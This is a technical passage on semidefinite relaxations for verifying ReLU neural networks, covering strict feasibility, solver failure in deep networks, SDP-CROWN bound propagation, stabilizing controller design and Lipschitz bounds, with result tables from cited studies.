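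| Exact form and all cross products | 2n² + n | 20,100 | 2,001,000 |

At each step, a standard interior-point solver solves a linear system with one unknown per multiplier. If the system is dense, the work grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. Tripling the multipliers therefore multiplies this work by up to 27, whatever the size of the network. Including all cross products makes the work grow with the sixth power of n instead of the third. Limiting the products to blocks of neurons, as Khalife and colleagues do, avoids this growth.

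The complete set of homogeneous constraints requires 2ⁿ matrix conditions, so it is practical only for very small n. On their four-neuron loop, Vahedi Noori and colleagues computed 20 gain bounds in 22.1 seconds with the complete set and 17.5 seconds with products and complementarity.

### Strict feasibility

Exact constraints can also make a semidefinite program numerically fragile, because they can rule out strict feasibility. The lifted relaxation is strictly feasible if some allowed matrix P is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are greater than zero). An interior-point solver moves through such matrices towards the optimum while it improves the multipliers of the dual problem, and it stops when the two objective values almost agree. If both problems are strictly feasible, both have optimal solutions and their optimal values are equal. Otherwise, a gap may remain between the two values,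 or the multipliers may grow without limit.

The network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) from an earlier section shows the second problem. Its cross products force the average of (y₁ − y₂ − x)² to be zero, so every allowed P has a zero eigenvalue. This is why the multiplier 1/(4d) grew as the bound d approached zero.

A single neuron that is always off, such as one with x between −2 and −1, can have the same effect. By the one-neuron formula, at x ≈ −1.42 the sector condition lets the average y range over an interval of length 1.5. Adding the sign inequality y ≥ 0 leaves only the values from 0 to about 0.04. The relaxation still allows a positive definite P, but there is little room for one. If the analyst also adds the correct bounds 0 ≤ y ≤ 0, they become Y ≤ 0 in the lifted matrix, where Y is the diagonal entry for y². Y must then be zero, and a matrix with a zero on its diagonal cannot be positive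 definite.

Without separate bounds on the hidden neurons, replacing the sector inequality with the complementarity equality cannot destroy strict feasibility. Suppose a positive definite P satisfies the sector inequality Y ≤ Z at every hidden neuron, where Z is the entry for xy. Raising each diagonal entry Y to Z keeps P positive definite, because adding to diagonal entries never lowers an eigenvalue. It also preserves the sign inequalities, which do not involve Y. Upper bounds on the neurons can destroy strict feasibility, because they may stop Y from reaching Z.

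### Why deep networks are harder for the solver

Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, measured how the interior of the relaxation's feasible set shrinks as networks get deeper. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels, then searched for the allowed matrix with the largest minimum eigenvalue, using 512-bit arithmetic to limit rounding errors. For handwritten digits, this eigenvalue averaged about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers and 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten or more layers it was zero to within numerical error, and with 16 layers the solver failed on every problem.

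This is partly because a deeper network has more neurons, any of which may always be off. Preprocessing removes many such neurons, but finding all of them is nearly as hard as the original verification problem.

Ueda and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue. The bound is small if some neuron has very small incoming weights and bias, but it also contains a factor that usually grows from layer to layer. The decline with depth therefore does not follow from the theorem, and the evidence for it is experimental.

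They then tried five remedies on full-resolution digit images, using ordinary double-precision arithmetic. They counted a problem as solved if the gap between the two objective values fell below 10⁻⁶. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by two existing methods and three of the remedies.

| Layers | Raghunathan and colleagues | Batten and colleagues | Tolerance of 0.01 in complementarity | Leaky relaxation | No bounds on hidden neurons |
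|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98 | 82 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| 10 | 14 | 2 | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 66 |

The other two remedies rescaled the matrix or the network's weights. Each solved 88% of the problems at eight layers and 8% at ten. Across all depths from two to 16 layers, Raghunathan and colleagues' method left 41% of the problems unsolved. Dropping the bounds on hidden neurons solved 88% of those problems.

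The leaky relaxation uses the sector inequality instead of complementarity and replaces y ≥ 0 with y ≥ 0.01x. It hardly helped. This fits the argument about diagonal entries, because the relaxation still prevents Y from exceeding Z. The tolerance lets Y exceed Z by up to 0.01 and helped much more, but it also loosened the bounds noticeably. The most successful remedy keeps all three exact constraints at every neuron.

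Dropping the bounds barely changed the optimal values in these tests. Ueda and colleagues probably generalize too far when they conclude that the bounds are harmful and bring no benefit. They could compare values only on problems that every method solved, which excludes the deepest networks, and their layers were narrow. Raghunathan and colleagues' method, by contrast, depended on such bounds in their experiments. It is therefore worth testing both with and without the bounds.

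A run that fails to converge may still yield a proof, because the multipliers in a certificate need not be optimal.

Another possible remedy is facial reduction, which rewrites the program in fewer dimensions so that a positive definite matrix exists again. Deleting an always-off neuron is the simplest case. The general procedure requires solving more semidefinite programs, which may also have numerical problems, and Ueda and colleagues did not test it.

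### Using the exact form in bound propagation

Bound propagation avoids semidefinite programs by replacing each ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds and carrying them through the network layer by layer. It works well when each input varies within its own interval. When the inputs instead vary within a Euclidean ball, the method first encloses the ball in a box. With n inputs, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

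Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, derive linear bounds for the ball itself from the exact form. For a ball around zero, the derivation is short. Suppose we want a lower bound on Σcᵢyᵢ with slopes gᵢ. Write wᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ for the negative part, so that

cᵢyᵢ − gᵢxᵢ = (cᵢ − gᵢ)yᵢ + gᵢwᵢ.

By the exact form, one of yᵢ and wᵢ is zero and the other equals |xᵢ|. The expression is therefore at least mᵢ|xᵢ|, where mᵢ is the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ and 0. Summing over the neurons and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

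Σcᵢyᵢ ≥ Σgᵢxᵢ − ρ√(Σmᵢ²).

Bound propagation on the enclosing box has Σ|mᵢ| in place of the square root, which can be up to √n times as large.

One example is −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc, with slopes of −½. Here m₁ = m₂ = −½, so the new bound is −½(x₁ + x₂) − 0.707. Its minimum on the disc is −√2 ≈ −1.414, the same as the function's true minimum. The box bound has 1 in place of 0.707, so its minimum on the disc is −1.707.

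The sector condition would give the same bound in this example, but a weaker one if the output weights were +1. With a slope of ½, the exact form gives y − ½x = ½|x| ≥ 0. The sector condition also allows y = 0 at positive x, so it gives only y − ½x ≥ −½ρ.

For a ball around another point, Chiu and colleagues take the dual of the semidefinite relaxation and obtain a similar formula with one extra parameter, the multiplier of the ball constraint. The formula is valid for every positive value of this parameter, so a verifier can tune the parameter and the slopes together by gradient steps. Each layer needs one extra parameter, whereas a full semidefinite method uses about n² matrix entries for a layer of n neurons.

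Tests of the method used 200 images per network. The table shows the percentage of images that each method certified and the average time per image. The attack column shows the percentage still classified correctly under a gradient attack, which is an upper limit on the percentage that can be certified. GCP-CROWN adds case splitting and cutting planes to bound propagation. The norm method multiplies together the largest stretching factor of each weight matrix, and its time is the total for the network.

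| Network | Attack | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Norms | Full SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 54 | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 1.5 (1.2 s) | 41 (173 s) | 29 (0.02 s) | 53 (0.3 h) |
| Digits, large convolutional | 84 | 79.5 (88 s) | 0 (66 s) | 0 (309 s) | 77 (1 s) | – |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 59.5 | 49.5 (16 s) | 0 (8.7 s) | 3 (290 s) | 33 (0.3 s) | – |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 72.5 | 63.5 (73 s) | 2.5 (47 s) | 6 (286 s) | 47.5 (1.2 s) | – |

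The last network has about 65,000 neurons, and full semidefinite methods become impractical above roughly 10,000. On the one network where a comparison was possible, the full method certified 53% of the images and SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%, so the faster method loses a good deal of precision. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to keep their sensitivity to input changes small, so the results may be weaker for networks trained in the usual way.

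Other recent work tries to reduce the computation that the full relaxation requires. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) cites a first-order solver for the dual problem that reduced the memory and time needed by the method of Raghunathan and colleagues. Ueda and colleagues expect a lack of strict feasibility to affect such solvers even more. *(DNN)^2* (2026) takes the relaxation with nonnegative entries and factorises the lifted matrix as VVᵀ, where V has few columns. This makes the matrix automatically positive semidefinite but the problem nonconvex, so multipliers are still needed to confirm a solution. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) targets large datasets with many classes, where the usual formulation requires a separate bound for every wrong class.

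### When every gain satisfies the property

The sector condition is enough to imply the property if the property holds for every choice of gains between 0 and 1, including gains that vary from neuron to neuron and from input to input, because the condition admits only networks with such gains. The S-procedure may still fail to prove it.

Consider the loop s⁺ = 0.5s + 0.4 ReLU(s). Any gain between 0 and 1 multiplies the state by a factor between 0.5 and 0.9, so the loop is stable whatever the gain. With y for the neuron's output, the sector-only certificate is

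0.81s² − (s⁺)² = 0.72y(s − y) + 0.56(s − y)².

Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so the state shrinks by at least 10% per step. The exact form cannot improve this bound, because the state of the ReLU loop shrinks by exactly 10% per step for every positive s.

For feedforward networks, the sector condition gives the right upper bound when all the weights after the first layer are nonnegative. In the first layer, it allows no output above max(0, x). The next layer's pre-activations and outputs therefore cannot exceed their true values, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Lower bounds for such networks may still need the sign inequalities.

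### One proof for many activation functions

The certificate for s⁺ = 0.5s + 0.4 ReLU(s) remains valid if tanh or leaky ReLU replaces ReLU. This is useful if the designer has not yet chosen the activation function, or if the loop contains other components known only to lie in a sector. Junnarkar and colleagues, for example, allow such components in the system that their network controls.

The sector condition also makes it easier to design a controller. Stability analysis takes the network's weights as given and searches for multipliers and a Lyapunov function. In design the weights are unknown too, and the matrix inequality contains products of unknowns, which make the search nonconvex. Junnarkar and colleagues remove these products in two stages. They first replace the post-activation y with z = 2y − x. Since

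y(y − x) = (z² − x²)/4,

the sector condition becomes z² ≤ x², with no product of x and z. Standard matrix manipulations and a change of variables then make the whole condition linear in the new unknowns. For a linear system under control, the new condition is equivalent to the original one, so nothing is lost.

Training can then alternate between a gradient step that increases the controller's reward and a convex program that returns the weights to the set of weights that have a stability proof. Products that link neurons generally contain terms in both x and z, so the derivation would not apply directly to them.

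### Differences between two inputs

For some questions, the sector condition describes ReLU exactly. If a neuron receives x in one run and x′ in another, its inputs differ by Δx = x − x′ and its outputs by Δy = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x′). Since ReLU has slopes between 0 and 1, Δy lies between 0 and Δx.

Every pair in the double wedge also occurs. For any positive t and any k between 0 and 1, the inputs x = kt and x′ = −(1 − k)t give Δx = t and Δy = kt. Swapping the two inputs reverses the sign of both differences, which gives the pairs with negative Δx. Equal inputs give the origin.

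The exact constraints on a single run fail for differences between two runs. For example, x = 1 and x′ = −1 give Δx = 2 and Δy = 1, which violates both Δy ≥ Δx and complementarity. Swapping the two inputs makes Δy negative, which violates Δy ≥ 0.

Lipschitz bounds rely on this description. A network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest L such that any two outputs differ by at most L times the distance between their inputs. The standard semidefinite method, LipSDP, gives each neuron one nonnegative multiplier for its sector condition on differences and minimises the resulting upper bound on L. Biases do not affect the bound because they cancel when one run is subtracted from the other.

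These constraints link each layer only to the one before it, which allows faster approximations. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) describes several. ECLipsE solves one small semidefinite program per layer and comes close to LipSDP's bounds. ECLipsE-Fast replaces these programs with formulas and usually gives looser bounds.

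For a network in a feedback loop, Wang and colleagues use one of these algorithms to choose the multipliers of all but the last layer. They then solve a semidefinite program whose size depends on the rest of the loop and the widths of the last two layers, but not on the network's depth. The resulting certificate shows that any two runs of the loop converge to each other, for any activation function that passes through the origin and has slopes between 0 and 1.

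The same simplification helps during training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) uses the change of variables from controller design to search for weights and a Lipschitz bound together. The computation in its semidefinite step grows with the cube of the number of neurons. If the condition is separated completely by layer, the best bound is the product of the weight matrices' norms, as in the table above. On the large digit network in that table, this crude bound still certified 77% of the images in about one second, compared with 79.5% for SDP-CROWN.

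### A looser bound from separate multipliers

An exact description of each neuron's differences does not guarantee an exact Lipschitz bound. Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested a network with three inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and two outputs. LipSDP gave a bound of 1.2528. When they used every quadratic constraint that holds for differences of ReLU outputs, including those that couple several neurons, the bound fell to 1.1817. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the new bound is correct to the digits given. The calculation took 3.6 seconds instead of 0.3. It requires 4ⁿ copositivity conditions for n neurons, which is 64 for this network but more than a million for ten neurons.

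The higher value comes from the S-procedure, not the sector condition. Replacing each of the three neurons with a gain in [0,1] makes the network a linear map, whose norm is largest when each gain is 0 or 1. With the published weights, the maximum is 1.1817, reached when all gains equal 1, and two other combinations come within 0.002 of it. The sector condition therefore implies the correct bound, but the S-procedure cannot prove it with one multiplier per neuron. The coupled constraints exclude no further gain networks and only give the proof more terms to combine.

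In other networks, the sector condition on differences is too loose. The network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. When the input changes by Δx, the output changes by (k₁ + k₂)Δx, where k₁ and k₂ are the gains of the two ReLUs over that change. The sector condition allows k₁ = k₂ = 1, so the best Lipschitz bound it gives is 2. In the actual network, k₁ + k₂ is always 1 because only one of the neurons can be on at any input.

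Coupled constraints on differences do not help here. Two neurons with unrelated inputs could both have a gain of 1, so every valid constraint on the differences alone must allow that case. The proof must use the values in each run, where the cross products and complementarity give g(x) = x, and the correct constant follows from this.
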